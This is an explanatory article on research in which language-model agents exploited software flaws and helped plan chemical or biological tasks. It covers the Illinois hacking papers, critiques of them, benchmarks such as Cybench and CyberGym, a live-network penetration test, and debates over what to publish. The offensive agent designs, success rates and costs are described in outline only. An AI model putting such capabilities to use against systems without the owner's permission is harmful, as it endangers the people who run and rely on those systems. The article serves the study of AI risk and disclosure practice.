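# Academic demonstrations of language-model agents performing hazardous tasks

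## What the studies tested and what their authors could hold back

Language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, are programs that respond to text with text. Since 2023, university researchers have published studies in which these models carried out, or helped people plan, tasks that could do serious harm, such as making dangerous chemicals, breaking into computer systems, and acquiring pathogens. Some authors wanted to warn about the risks, while others were mainly building a useful tool. All had to decide how much of their work to publish.

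The first studies were in chemistry. In April 2023, *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) described a system, later called Coscientist, that planned chemical reactions and ran them on laboratory robots. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* described a second system, ChemCrow, the same month. In June 2023, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) reported on a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which students with no background in the life sciences spent an hour asking models how a non-expert might obtain a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. In 2024, a group at the University of Illinois began testing whether models could break into copies of real programs. The group's papers include *LLM Agents can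 Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024).

### Agents and chatbots

The chemistry and software studies tested language-model agents. An agent is a language model that chooses its own next steps and is connected to tools such as a browser, a terminal or lab equipment. A person types in a goal, and the model replies with a request, such as to open a web page or run a piece of code. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to produce its next request. This repeats until the task is finished or the run hits a limit.

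Definitions of an agent differ in how much independence they require. Fang and colleagues require only that a system can use tools and react to their output, and treat planning and delegating to other agents as optional. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires planning, several steps with uncertain outcomes, and little or no human oversight. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 commercial products, includes only systems that can reliably make at least three tool calls on their own and can change things on a computer. It also requires generality, which a system built for a single field would lack. The version of *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* that *Nature* published in December 2023 uses the qualified term "(semi-)autonomous" for Coscientist.

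According to Staufer and colleagues, chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, whereas an agent can cause it directly. The MIT students used chatbots, so a person would still have had to carry out the advice. The exercise showed what models would tell a novice, but it did not test whether the novice could act on it.

### What a successful run measures

All of these studies are demonstrations, meaning that they set out to show that a model can do a task. Uplift, by contrast, is how much better people do a task with a model than with ordinary resources such as web search, and measuring it requires a comparison group. For example, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy of novices who had access to language models with that of novices restricted to the internet. A demonstration can succeed even if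 the model provides no uplift, because a search engine would have served just as well. A model that cannot finish a task alone may still save a person weeks of work.

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner did not intend. Many known flaws are listed in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and the text of an entry is its CVE description. A one-day vulnerability is a flaw that is already public but still unpatched on some systems. Fang and colleagues describe a timeline in which someone discovers the flaw, its description becomes public, and the operator of a given system later installs the fix. The attacker works between the last two events, using the public description. Many descriptions don't include instructions, so the attacker still has to work out the steps.

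A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw unknown to the software's maker. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term in roughly this sense, for flaws that are unpublished and previously unknown. Some studies use it more loosely, for any flaw that the experimenters did not describe to the agent. The looser sense supports a weaker claim, because the flaw may already be in the public catalogue and may have appeared in the model's training data.

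Researchers run these attacks in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a system, to avoid harming anyone. This requires rebuilding the flawed version of the program, which they generally cannot do for closed-source products, so they tend to test open-source software.

Success rates in this literature are often reported as "pass at 5", the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in five tries. This figure can be much higher than the success rate of a single run. In the experiment of Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 86.7% on pass at 5 (13 of 15 flaws), but only 40% of its individual runs succeeded. If every run had the same independent chance *p* of success, pass at 5 would be 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, or about 92% for *p* = 0.4. The real figure is somewhat lower, as expected when some flaws are much harder than others, because repeated tries at a hard one tend to all fail. Pass at 5 is more relevant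 when an attacker can retry easily and unnoticed, while the single-run rate is more relevant when a failed attempt sets off an alarm or uses up scarce material.

### The layers of a publication

This work is dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. An agent that can break into a flawed web server is useful to an owner who wants to test the server and to a thief. Publishing such work therefore carries an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term, describes several kinds in *Information Hazards* (2011), and three matter here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable reader could develop without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points out an especially potent possibility, even one already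 in print, because this saves an adversary from searching through countless ways of doing harm to find the promising ones.

A paper about an agent can carry all three, at different depths. Its contents run roughly from the least specific to the most:

| Layer | What it contains | What it adds for someone repeating the work |
|---|---|---|
| That the task is possible | A sentence in the abstract | A reason to try |
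| Success rates | How often each model succeeded | Which model to use, and whether the effort is likely to pay |
| Task list | The flaws, compounds or questions in the test | Where the system works and where it fails |
| Architecture | The system's parts and how they exchange messages | A plan for building one |
| Prompts | The exact instructions to the model | Wording that may have taken much trial and error |
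| Code | The working program | A system to run, with little skill needed |
| Raw outputs | Logs of what the model wrote and did | The hazardous answer itself, if a run produced one |

Authors can stop at any of these layers, but they can't withhold the top one if they publish at all. Readers of a paper that reports a success learn that success is possible, and Bostrom notes that this knowledge alone can make it more likely that someone else will repeat the achievement.

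Each layer also helps different people. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Working code extends that zone to people with little skill, while a highly skilled reader could rebuild the code from the paper. In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) likewise identify ready-to-use software as the output most likely to help adversaries with minimal technical ability or only a weak motive.

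Both of those papers grew out of debates about researchers who had trained their own model and could keep it private. Most of the researchers who studied agents could withhold less. The successful software agent and Coscientist both relied on GPT-4 as their most powerful component, but it belonged to OpenAI and other people could also use it. The researchers controlled only the instructions, the connecting code and the records of what happened.

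Which details are dangerous also varies by field. In software, the prompt and code turn a general finding into a working attack tool. A chemistry agent's logs may contain a procedure that is hazardous even without an agent. The MIT exercise involved no new software to withhold, so the sensitive part was the chatbots' answers.

### Ways of holding back

Ovadya and Whittlestone divide the release decision into what authors release, when, and to whom, and object to treating it as a yes-or-no choice. Four practices recur in the literature, and they affect different parts of this decision.

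Withholding means leaving a whole component, such as code or prompts, out of the publication. Boiko and colleagues did this in their preprint, citing safety and promising data, code and prompts in later versions. Redaction means removing particular details from a published document, such as the name of a substance in the log of a run. It leaves other scientists more to examine than withholding does, but the authors have to guess correctly which details matter and whether a reader could infer them from the context.

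Managed access means releasing withheld material only to applicants whose identity and purpose somebody has checked. It depends on that checking, which academics have rarely had the means to do well; Ovadya and Whittlestone describe researchers trying to vet requests through error-prone Google searches. Another weakness is that people who receive a downloadable component can pass it on to colleagues without the originators noticing, as Solaiman (2023) points out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, though she still considers the restriction a useful barrier. Fang and colleagues offered their prompt "upon request", which is looser than managed access because their paper sets no test for the person asking. The journal's reviewers could use Coscientist through a web application while its full code stayed private, and the public got a simpler version.

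In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the affected vendor before telling the public, so that the vendor can fix it. This suits software because a fix is often quick to write and easy to distribute. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against extending the practice to other fields without checking that a comparable remedy exists. Some viruses still have no vaccine, for example, and early warning helps less when defenders have no remedy to use. The practice fits even the software studies imperfectly. Fang and colleagues told OpenAI of their results before publication, and OpenAI asked them to keep the prompts from the wider public. But the flaws in their test were already known. The new finding was GPT-4's ability to exploit them, which no vendor's patch removes.

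### Two questions to ask of each choice

Did the choice make harm harder? And could other scientists still check and use the result?

Judging whether withholding a layer reduced harm requires comparing the likely outcomes with and without its publication. Withholding it achieved little if would-be attackers could have rebuilt it in an afternoon, but it achieved something if they would have needed months or given up, even though it never stopped experts. Ovadya and Whittlestone observe that delay can also be useful if defenders use the time. However, a detail kept from attackers is usually also kept from people trying to block the attack.

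Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers should not base release decisions on the common argument that restraint is pointless because another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what decision the whole field should adopt, since otherwise every group can use the next one as an excuse. That is a sensible rule for deciding what to release, but it does not settle what happened afterwards. An independent rebuilding of the work is among the best evidence for that.

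To check a result, others need to run the same system on the same tasks or at least read the logs, but they may need only the general design to use it. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis on how the AI field shares its work, compares code to a laboratory notebook because releasing it lets others reproduce the experiment, and adds that releasing the model lets them confirm that it performs as described. But much of what people need to check a result is also what they would need to imitate it. Solaiman sorts the components of an AI system into those that help outsiders analyse its risks and those that help them replicate it, but concedes that the two groups overlap.

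Fang and colleagues could not tell why an agent in another group's security study had apparently performed so much worse than theirs, because that group had not released its details. They guessed that the prompt explained most of the gap, but they also left their own prompt out of the public version of their paper.

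## Sandbox experiments in which agents exploited known software flaws

In February, April and June 2024, Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and his collaborators posted three papers on agents that break into software. Almost all the successes came from versions of GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, so the scores are out of date. The dispute over what the papers proved is still worth following because it was largely about what Kang and his collaborators left out.

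### Test websites, February 2024

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, built websites with working databases and planted 15 flaws in them, rated easy, medium or hard. For each flaw, the agent had ten minutes to reach a goal, such as stealing private user data, without being told which flaw to look for. It could operate a browser and a terminal, run code, and read six documents on web hacking that the researchers had collected from the public internet. Each of the ten models tested got five tries at each flaw.

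GPT-4 exploited 11 of the 15 flaws, and 42.7% of its runs succeeded. It exploited all four easy flaws, five of the six medium ones and two of the five hard ones. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, exploited one. The other eight models, all open-source, exploited none. The best of the eight, OpenChat 3.5, tried the right kind of attack about a quarter of the time but could not use the website's responses to complete it. It seems to have struggled more with adjusting to feedback than with knowing how to hack.

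The researchers then tested the GPT-4 agent with parts removed. Without the documents, or with a less detailed prompt, it exploited none of the hard flaws and few of the medium ones. With both changes, it did about as well as GPT-3.5. The paper withholds details of both parts. It gives the documents' subjects but not their titles, and offers the full prompt only to researchers who ask for it. But the documents were already public, and the paper reports that the agent can be built with standard tools in as few as 85 lines of code.

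The researchers did not release their work in full because they judged that the harms would outweigh the benefits. They cited a common practice in computer security, where researchers describe an attack in outline but withhold the code and detailed instructions to give others time to put defences in place. They told OpenAI of the results before publishing.

The researchers also tested the agent on about 50 live websites, choosing ones that looked old and possibly unmaintained. It found one flaw, on a site that recorded no personal information. They tried to contact the site's creator but could not, and they did not disclose which site it was. In their impact statement, they say they used sandboxing to avoid affecting real systems or breaking the law, but the tests on live sites were not sandboxed.

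In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024), the security researcher Chris Rohlf pointed out that conventional tools had automated several of these attacks for years, and that the researchers had not compared their agent with any of those tools. He complained that their paper hardly described the test sites, so outsiders could not tell how hard they were. He also took the agent's single find among 50 live sites as a sign that its sandbox score didn't carry over to the internet. That last point is weaker than it looks, since nobody knows how many of the 50 had a flaw to find.

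### Fifteen published flaws, April 2024

The next experiment, Fang and colleagues' study of one-day vulnerabilities, addressed some of these complaints by using flaws in real programs and running two widely used vulnerability scanners for comparison. Fourteen of the 15 flaws came from the CVE catalogue. The last came from a 2017 academic paper on a kind of database attack that thieves had used to take $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. The set covered websites, Python packages, and software for managing containers (isolated environments for running programs). Eight flaws were rated "high" or "critical" in severity.

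The test set had to exclude flaws in closed-source products, along with many open-source flaws whose catalogue entries were too vague or whose software relied on old components that no longer worked together.

The agent was simple. It consisted of a standard open-source framework, a prompt, and access to a browser, a terminal, web search, file editing and a code interpreter. It was given the CVE description of the flaw. The researchers tested the same ten models as before and judged by hand whether each attack had worked.

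GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws, while the nine other models and both scanners exploited none. The scanners' result means little because they could not be run on several of the flaws, and scanners of this kind look for flaws but cannot exploit them on their own. The other models' result is more informative because they had the same tools and descriptions as GPT-4. The paper reports the impression that these models were much worse at using tools.

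GPT-4 failed to exploit two of the flaws. One was in a website whose style of navigation the agent could not handle. The detailed description of the other was in Chinese, which may have confused an agent working from an English prompt. Many of the successes required long sequences of actions. The average number of actions per run ranged from about 11 to about 49, depending on the flaw, and one successful attack took 100 steps, 70 of them to navigate the website.

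Without the CVE description, the agent had to find each flaw before exploiting it, and GPT-4's score fell from 13 flaws to one. It identified the correct flaw in five of 15 cases but could exploit only one of them. It took nearly as many actions as it had with the description (21.3 on average, compared with 24.3), apparently because it tended to settle on one type of attack and try variations of it without going back to consider others.

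### How much 13 out of 15 can show

Fifteen flaws make a small test. The Wilson interval is a standard way to put error bars on a proportion from a small sample. For an observed share *p* of *n* cases, it runs between the two values of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 13/15 and *n* = 15, the midpoint is 0.79 and the half-width is 0.17, which gives a range of about 62% to 96%. The same formula applied to the other results gives:

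| Condition | Flaws exploited | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the CVE description | 13 of 15 | 87% | 62% to 96% |
| The same, only flaws published after GPT-4's training data ends | 9 of 11 | 82% | 52% to 95% |
| GPT-4 without the description | 1 of 15 | 7% | 1% to 30% |
| Any one of the other models | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0% to 20% |

The gap between scores with and without the description is far too large to be luck, and so is GPT-4's lead over the other models. The exact figure of 87%, which the press repeated widely, is much less certain. These intervals also assume that the 15 flaws were drawn at random from a larger pool, but the researchers used the flaws they could rebuild, and a flaw that is easy to rebuild is probably also simple and well documented. The score for published flaws in general could therefore lie outside the interval.

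### The cost comparison

The paper reports an average cost of $3.52 per run. Nearly all of that was for input, because the model has to read long web pages and terminal logs. An average run used 347,000 input tokens (word fragments, the unit in which OpenAI bills) at $10 per million, and only 1,700 output tokens at $30 per million. Since 40% of runs succeeded, an attacker would need an average of 2.5 runs per success, which would cost $8.80.

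The researchers assumed a human expert would need half an hour per flaw at $50 an hour, or $25, which makes the agent about 2.8 times cheaper. The gap was wider in the February paper, at $9.81 for the agent and roughly $80 for a human.

The researchers offered these numbers only as rough indications of a trend, and the April comparison is fragile. Nobody timed an expert on these 15 flaws, and the human would be cheaper if an expert needed under 11 minutes on average. The $8.80 figure also counts repeat successes on the same flaw, which don't help an attacker who already has access. Five runs on each of the 15 flaws would cost $264 and exploit 13 of them, or about $20 per exploited flaw, though an attacker who stopped at the first success would pay less. Neither estimate includes the cost of finding a vulnerable target.

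The argument from scale is stronger. As the paper says, anyone can run many copies of an agent at once, whereas experts are scarce. The paper also predicted that prices would fall. If that was right, agents would have become cheaper than experts even if they had no cost advantage at the time.

### OpenAI's request and the withheld prompt

The April paper names all 15 flaws, with their catalogue numbers, dates and severity ratings. It lists the types of tool, names the framework, and reports the success rates, the costs and the number of steps for each flaw. It omits the code and the prompt but gives their lengths. The code ran to 91 lines and the prompt to 1,056 tokens, perhaps 800 words.

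Fang and colleagues left the prompt out of the public version at OpenAI's request. They did not report OpenAI's reasons. They wrote that many papers on advanced models and on computer security omit specific details for ethical reasons, and cited OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 as an example.

That precedent fits only loosely, because OpenAI had built GPT-3 and controlled who could use it, whereas the Illinois group could withhold only its own instructions and code. The security precedent from their February paper doesn't fit well either. Withholding the details of an attack makes sense while a vendor prepares a fix, but these flaws were already public. Withholding the prompt could still give operators who had not yet patched some extra time, at least against attackers who could not write a good prompt themselves.

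The ethics statement covers only the prompt. The authors also did not release the agent's code or the logs of its runs and gave no separate reason for this, though critics turned out to need the logs most.

### Rohlf's objection

About ten days after the paper appeared, Rohlf (2024) published a second critique, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. He reported finding public exploits, meaning working attack code or instructions, for 11 of the flaws. Most were only a few lines long, and the entries in the official US vulnerability database linked to them. Because the agent could search the web, he argued, it had probably fetched existing exploits and applied them. In his view, this made GPT-4 an "intelligent scanner and crawler", useful for automation, but did not show that it could work out an attack from a description.

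He also ran a small test in which he gave GPT-4 only the CVE description of one flaw. GPT-4 failed because the description leaves out a detail that the public exploits contain.

The experiment's main safeguard against memorised exploits was the date of the flaws. Eleven of the 15 became public after GPT-4's training data ended on November 6, 2023, so the model could not have memorised exploits for them. The agent exploited nine of those 11. However, an agent with a search engine can still look up material published after the cutoff.

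The run without CVE descriptions also doesn't show whether the agent devised its attacks or found them online. A description tells the agent where the flaw is, which would help it devise an attack, but it also supplies search terms, so removing it would sharply lower the score in either case. A better test would have kept the description and switched off web search, but the paper reports no such run. When the agent had to find flaws itself, it identified five and exploited one. This gives some support to Rohlf's view, because an agent that was good at devising attacks would be expected to exploit more of the flaws it identified. However, "identifying" a flaw may have meant little more than naming the right type, and by then the agent had used up much of its context window.

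Two points support the paper. First, Rohlf found no public exploit for four of the flaws, and GPT-4 failed on only two overall, so it must have exploited at least two of those four. He doesn't list the four, however, and some may be older flaws covered in GPT-4's training data. Second, nine other models had the same search tool and descriptions but exploited none of the flaws. GPT-4 still had to adapt whatever it found to a particular system and carry out dozens of steps.

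Rohlf was right that the paper does not show GPT-4 inventing exploits. But his title overstates the opposite case, since his evidence is one attempt on one flaw, apparently made without the agent's tools. The claim that GPT-4 could exploit one-day vulnerabilities still holds, because an attacker in that scenario can consult the whole internet, including published exploits. The agent's contribution was to do unattended the work a person would otherwise have done by hand.

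Anyone with the logs could have checked within minutes whether the agent had downloaded exploits. Rohlf made the same complaint about the two failures. He suspected that a better browser connection would have fixed one, and GPT-4 easily explained the Chinese text in the other when he tried it, but he could not test either idea without the unpublished code. He saw no risk in releasing everything. He wrote that the security community values openness and that people should assume criminals already have similar tools, so secrecy only leaves defenders short of information. He gave no evidence for that assumption. But if he was right about the 11 exploits, anyone attacking those flaws could already use those exploits directly instead of prompting an agent.

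Kang and his co-authors do not appear to have answered Rohlf publicly. Kang had conceded part of the point in Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024), published three days before Rohlf's post, where he said that the agent "doesn't unlock new capabilities an expert human couldn't do". The group's next experiment also closed the loophole, although the paper on it does not mention Rohlf.

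### Teams of agents and "zero-day" flaws

In June 2024 the group returned to the case where GPT-4 had done badly, attacking a flaw without a description of it. A reviewed and revised version of the work, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026), appeared in March 2026 at a conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It describes a system that divides the work among several agents. A planner explores the website and decides what looks promising. A manager chooses which of six agents to send in, most of them specialists in one common type of web flaw, and passes on what earlier attempts found. A specialist that hits a dead end can stop, and the manager tries another. This was meant to avoid the single agent's tendency to stick with its first idea.

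Zhu and colleagues use "zero-day" loosely. They define it as a flaw unknown to whoever runs the system, but all 14 flaws in their test had entries in the public CVE catalogue, dated between February and May 2024. The flaws were new only to the agents, because the model's training data ended earlier and the prompt did not include the descriptions. The researchers also checked by hand that the agents did not look the flaws up. In *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) wrote, "The LLMs aren't finding new vulnerabilities," and took "zero-day" to mean that the models had not trained on them.

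The researchers gave the agents login details where an attack required an account, and gave the specialists a handful of public documents on their type of flaw. A real attacker could arrange much the same help.

With GPT-4, the team of agents exploited 42% of the flaws in at least one of five tries (pass-at-5), and 18% of single runs succeeded. The pass-at-5 score was twice that of the earlier single agent without descriptions of the flaws, and a little over half that agent's score with them. Two large open-source models, a general-purpose multi-agent system and the conventional scanners exploited none of the flaws. The team's organisation seems to explain much of its success, since sending in specialists at random cut the pass-at-5 score to a sixth. Because the test included only 14 flaws, the confidence interval around 42% is wide, from about 21% to 67%.

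Some flaws went unexploited because the vulnerable page was hard to find. In one case, nothing on the website mentioned it. o3, a later OpenAI model built for extended reasoning, did slightly worse, at 36%, which suggests that a design built around one model's weaknesses may not suit a later model. In 30% of its attempts, o3 copied commands from the documents without adapting them to the site.

Each run cost $4.39, which came to about $24 per success. An expert would cost $75 if the work took an hour and a half, as the authors assumed.

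These results are lower than the ones that first made the news. In the June 2024 version, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) reported 53% on pass at 5 and 33.3% per run. The text of that version mentions 15 flaws while the tables list 14, and the cost calculation uses a success rate of 18%, not 33.3%. At 33.3%, the cost per success would have been about $13. The revised paper has 14 flaws throughout, two of them new, and includes only flaws that the authors could exploit by hand. It does not explain why the scores changed. Outsiders could see the inconsistencies in the text, but without code or logs they could not determine which figure was correct.

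The group again told OpenAI of its findings, and OpenAI again asked for confidentiality, this time for the agents as a whole. Zhu and colleagues therefore released neither code nor prompts, but in other ways they published more than they had in 2024. Appendices outline what the prompts cover and name the documents, which the February 2024 paper had kept secret, and the main text explains how the agents fit together. Several of the same researchers were even more open with CVE-Bench, a later set of test flaws.

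Kang did not present the secrecy as much of a barrier. He told IT Brew, in *Teams of GPT-4 agents prove adept at autonomously exploiting zero days* (2024), that nothing prevented an attacker from using the same method, and that defenders could use it for cheap security testing. He said he published because the leading AI companies were reporting that their models were no better than automatic scanners at finding flaws. He thought this was wrong, and the success rates alone were enough to make that argument. Tests of chatbots understate the danger because a user has to describe the website to a chatbot, whereas an agent can inspect the site directly.

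### After GPT-4

Rohlf's April 2024 statement that there was little evidence of models exploiting complex or novel flaws was fair at the time but no longer holds. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) gave two agents a flaw in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript code, for which no public exploit existed. Both built working exploits by reading the source code, debugging, and trial and error, and they solved most of the challenges he set in under an hour. The objection to the 2024 study does not apply here because the agents had no exploit to copy. Heelan also published his code and the agents' raw data, so readers can check this themselves.

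Larger tests have produced similar results. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and the model built eight working exploits on its own. In *ExploitGym*, a 2026 test of whether agents can turn known flaws into attacks, Mythos Preview produced working exploits in 157 cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 120. By comparison, only one model succeeded in the Illinois one-day study, exploiting 13 mostly simple flaws.

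Control over such abilities has shifted towards the companies that run the models. Adams (2024), in *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites*, reports that Kang favoured a "two-tiered approach", in which the public would get a limited model and only authorised developers would get a less restricted one. *ExploitGym* ran its main experiments under an arrangement of this kind, through the companies' trusted-access programmes.

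## Later security studies that released their tools or tested live systems

The Illinois group kept its prompts private, but researchers at Stanford and Berkeley published their agents and the tests they ran on them. Most of their studies introduced a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring that anyone can run on a new model. The Illinois group released its own benchmark in March 2025. In December 2025, a Stanford-led team reported testing agents on a live university network.

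### Stanford's case for publishing

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 40 puzzles from four recent hacking competitions for professionals. In these "capture the flag" contests, teams break into deliberately flawed programs to retrieve a secret string, the flag. An agent solves a task by submitting the right string, so scoring needs no human judgement. According to competition records, the time the first team took to solve each puzzle ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours.

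Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most tasks of the eight models, seven of 40 (17.5%). Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

The Stanford researchers released all their code and data. In their ethics statement, they cite the Illinois papers as examples of the opposite choice and concede the main objections to openness: attackers could use the agent, later agents might do far more damage than older tools, and publication could bring that closer. They gave four reasons for publishing anyway. First, their agent resembles open-source tools for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Second, other groups had already released similar agents, so one more would add little risk. Third, governments considering regulation needed evidence of what agents could do. Fourth, other scientists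 cannot reproduce work whose code is secret.

The last two reasons have held up best. The UK and US AI safety institutes used Cybench in their joint test of a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before its release, and Anthropic used it to assess Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nobody outside Illinois could have used the 2024 experiments this way. Releasing Cybench also gave attackers little help, since the competition organisers had already published the puzzles with detailed write-ups, and the agent was a basic loop of acting and reading the result.

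The comparison with penetration-testing tools is weaker. Metasploit, the best-known example in the statement, needs an operator who knows how to use it, whereas an agent supplies some of that knowledge itself. The argument that similar work had already been released was fair in 2024, but two later Stanford papers repeat it, and by then Cybench was part of that earlier work. By this reasoning, each release makes the next look harmless, even if the releases together add a good deal of risk. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to ask what the whole field should do, not just one group, applies here too.

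### The Illinois group's benchmark

Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) released *CVE-Bench*, which provides data and code for testing agents on 40 flaws in free, open-source web applications. All 40 had "critical" severity ratings and were added to the public catalogue over six weeks in May and June 2024. An agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight goals, such as reading a secret database table or making the website unresponsive, and a program on the server checks the result. The researchers spent 5 to 24 hours preparing each flaw.

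The paper reports its results inconsistently. Its abstract gives a best score of 13%. The introduction gives 13% for agents with a description of the flaw, but the results section gives 25% for those agents and 13% for agents without a description. According to the logs, one agent sometimes got in through an easier flaw than the one the task was built around, which still counted as a success.

These problems did less harm than the inconsistencies in the group's June 2024 paper, because this time other researchers could run the test themselves. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later study that used the benchmark, an audit found faults in the original scoring, and two new versions of the benchmark changed how it was scored.

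In their impact statement, the Illinois researchers note that the flaws, exploits and software were already public. This doesn't explain why they changed course, because the flaws in their one-day study had been public too. They mention neither the earlier papers nor OpenAI's requests for confidentiality. They may have seen a difference between releasing a set of targets with a scoring system and releasing a working attacker. Their revised paper on teams of agents fits that reading, since it was published a year after CVE-Bench and still left out the code and prompts.

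### Finding flaws and fixing them

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested defence as well as attack. It used 40 flaws in 25 real systems. Companies had paid people "bug bounties" of between $10 and $30,485 for reporting these flaws. Agents had up to three attempts at each of three tasks: finding a flaw without being told about it, exploiting a flaw described in a report, and patching a flaw.

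Open-ended search is hard to score because an agent may find something the researchers did not expect, so they ran each attack on the flawed system and on patched copies, each with a different flaw fixed. If the attack worked on the original but failed on a copy, the agent had found the flaw fixed in that copy. The best agent found a flaw in 12.5% of tasks. The best scores for exploiting and patching flaws were 67.5% and 90%.

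The researchers released their code and the logs of every run, repeated the four reasons from Cybench, and added that work on patching favours defenders. Some of their results support this. OpenAI's coding agent, running on o3, patched 90% of the flaws but exploited only 47.5%. But the researchers' own agents showed no such advantage, and the patching score applies only when somebody has already found the flaw. A patch could also pass the tests while breaking another part of the program or leaving the flaw partly unfixed.

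*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues at Berkeley, 2025) is a much larger benchmark, with 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. The flaws came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs programs on random input to see what breaks. The agent receives a short description of the flaw and the unpatched source code, typically hundreds of thousands of lines, and has to write an input that crashes the program. It succeeds only if the same input does not crash the patched version, which shows that the input triggered the right flaw. CyberGym does not test the further step of turning a crash into a break-in.

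Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on the full set, at 17.9%. GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a sample of 300 tasks when it could reason at length. The benchmark's scores are much more precise than Cybench's because it has 1,507 tasks rather than 40. By the Wilson formula, the 95% interval is 16% to 20% around the 17.9% score and 9% to 32% around Cybench's 17.5%. The larger number of tasks also allowed a better check for memorisation. For each of four models, the researchers compared success on flaws disclosed before and after the model's training data ended, and found no significant difference.

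Wang and colleagues released their data and code. They included only flaws that developers had patched at least three months earlier, and argued that the collection therefore posed no immediate risk.

### Telling the maintainers first

That argument did not cover everything the Berkeley agents produced, because some of their inputs crashed programs that were supposed to be fixed. Of these 759 inputs, 35 still worked on the latest versions. After removing duplicates and tracing the causes by hand, the researchers identified nine previously unreported flaws, which had been present for an average of at least 969 days. They then had agents search 431 projects without any descriptions and confirmed another 25 flaws. All 34 were zero-day flaws in the strict sense, unlike the catalogued flaws in the Illinois experiments.

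Wang and colleagues reported all 34 to the projects' maintainers and promised to keep the crashing inputs private until a patch was available or 90 days had passed, a standard period in computer security. By the time of the paper, maintainers had patched ten.

This is coordinated disclosure. Once users install the patch, the report is no longer dangerous to them and the researchers can publish the details, so other scientists only have to wait. The Illinois group, which withheld its prompts, did not say when they would become safe to release.

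The 90-day limit puts pressure on slow maintainers, but it also allows publication before a fix exists. Once a patch is released, users who do not update remain exposed, and attackers can study the changes to work out what the flaw was. Some official patches also fail to remove the flaw completely. CyberGym found 18 past cases of this, one of which still affected the project's latest version.

Disclosure also creates work for the recipients, who have to check each report. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives an example from curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. Claude Mythos Preview produced five reports on curl, and only one described a real flaw, which was of low severity. Even so, curl's maintainers said there were not many false alarms.

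### Agents and professionals on a live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran their experiment on a large research university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. They paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for flaws and asked them to work for at least ten hours. They also ran six existing agents and two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other agents and a separate component checks their findings. One version used only GPT-5, and the other used a mixture of models.

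The safeguards were much stricter than in February 2024, when the Illinois group tried its agent on about 50 live websites. This university's disclosure policy gave testers legal protection and forbade destructive actions. A member of the research team watched every agent session, while the university's IT staff monitored the network. The team could stop an agent by ending its process, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. The team saw no agent leave the permitted area or do anything unsafe. The university fixed every flaw before the paper came out.

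Nobody knew how many flaws the network contained, so the researchers could not calculate a success rate. Instead, they added up points for each finding:

score = sum of (*T* + *W*)

Here *W* is the severity of the flaw, from 1 point for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw. *T* is technical difficulty, which is calculated from *D*, the difficulty of detecting the flaw, and *E*, the difficulty of exploiting it. *T* is *D* + *E* if the tester exploited the flaw, and *D* − 0.2*E* if the tester only confirmed that it was there.

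| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | Severity points | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 44 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with mixed models | 11 | 9 | 54 | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 | 8 | 45 | 90.0 |
| Third professional | 13 | 13 | 64 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 29 | 53.2 |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 26 | 38.6 |
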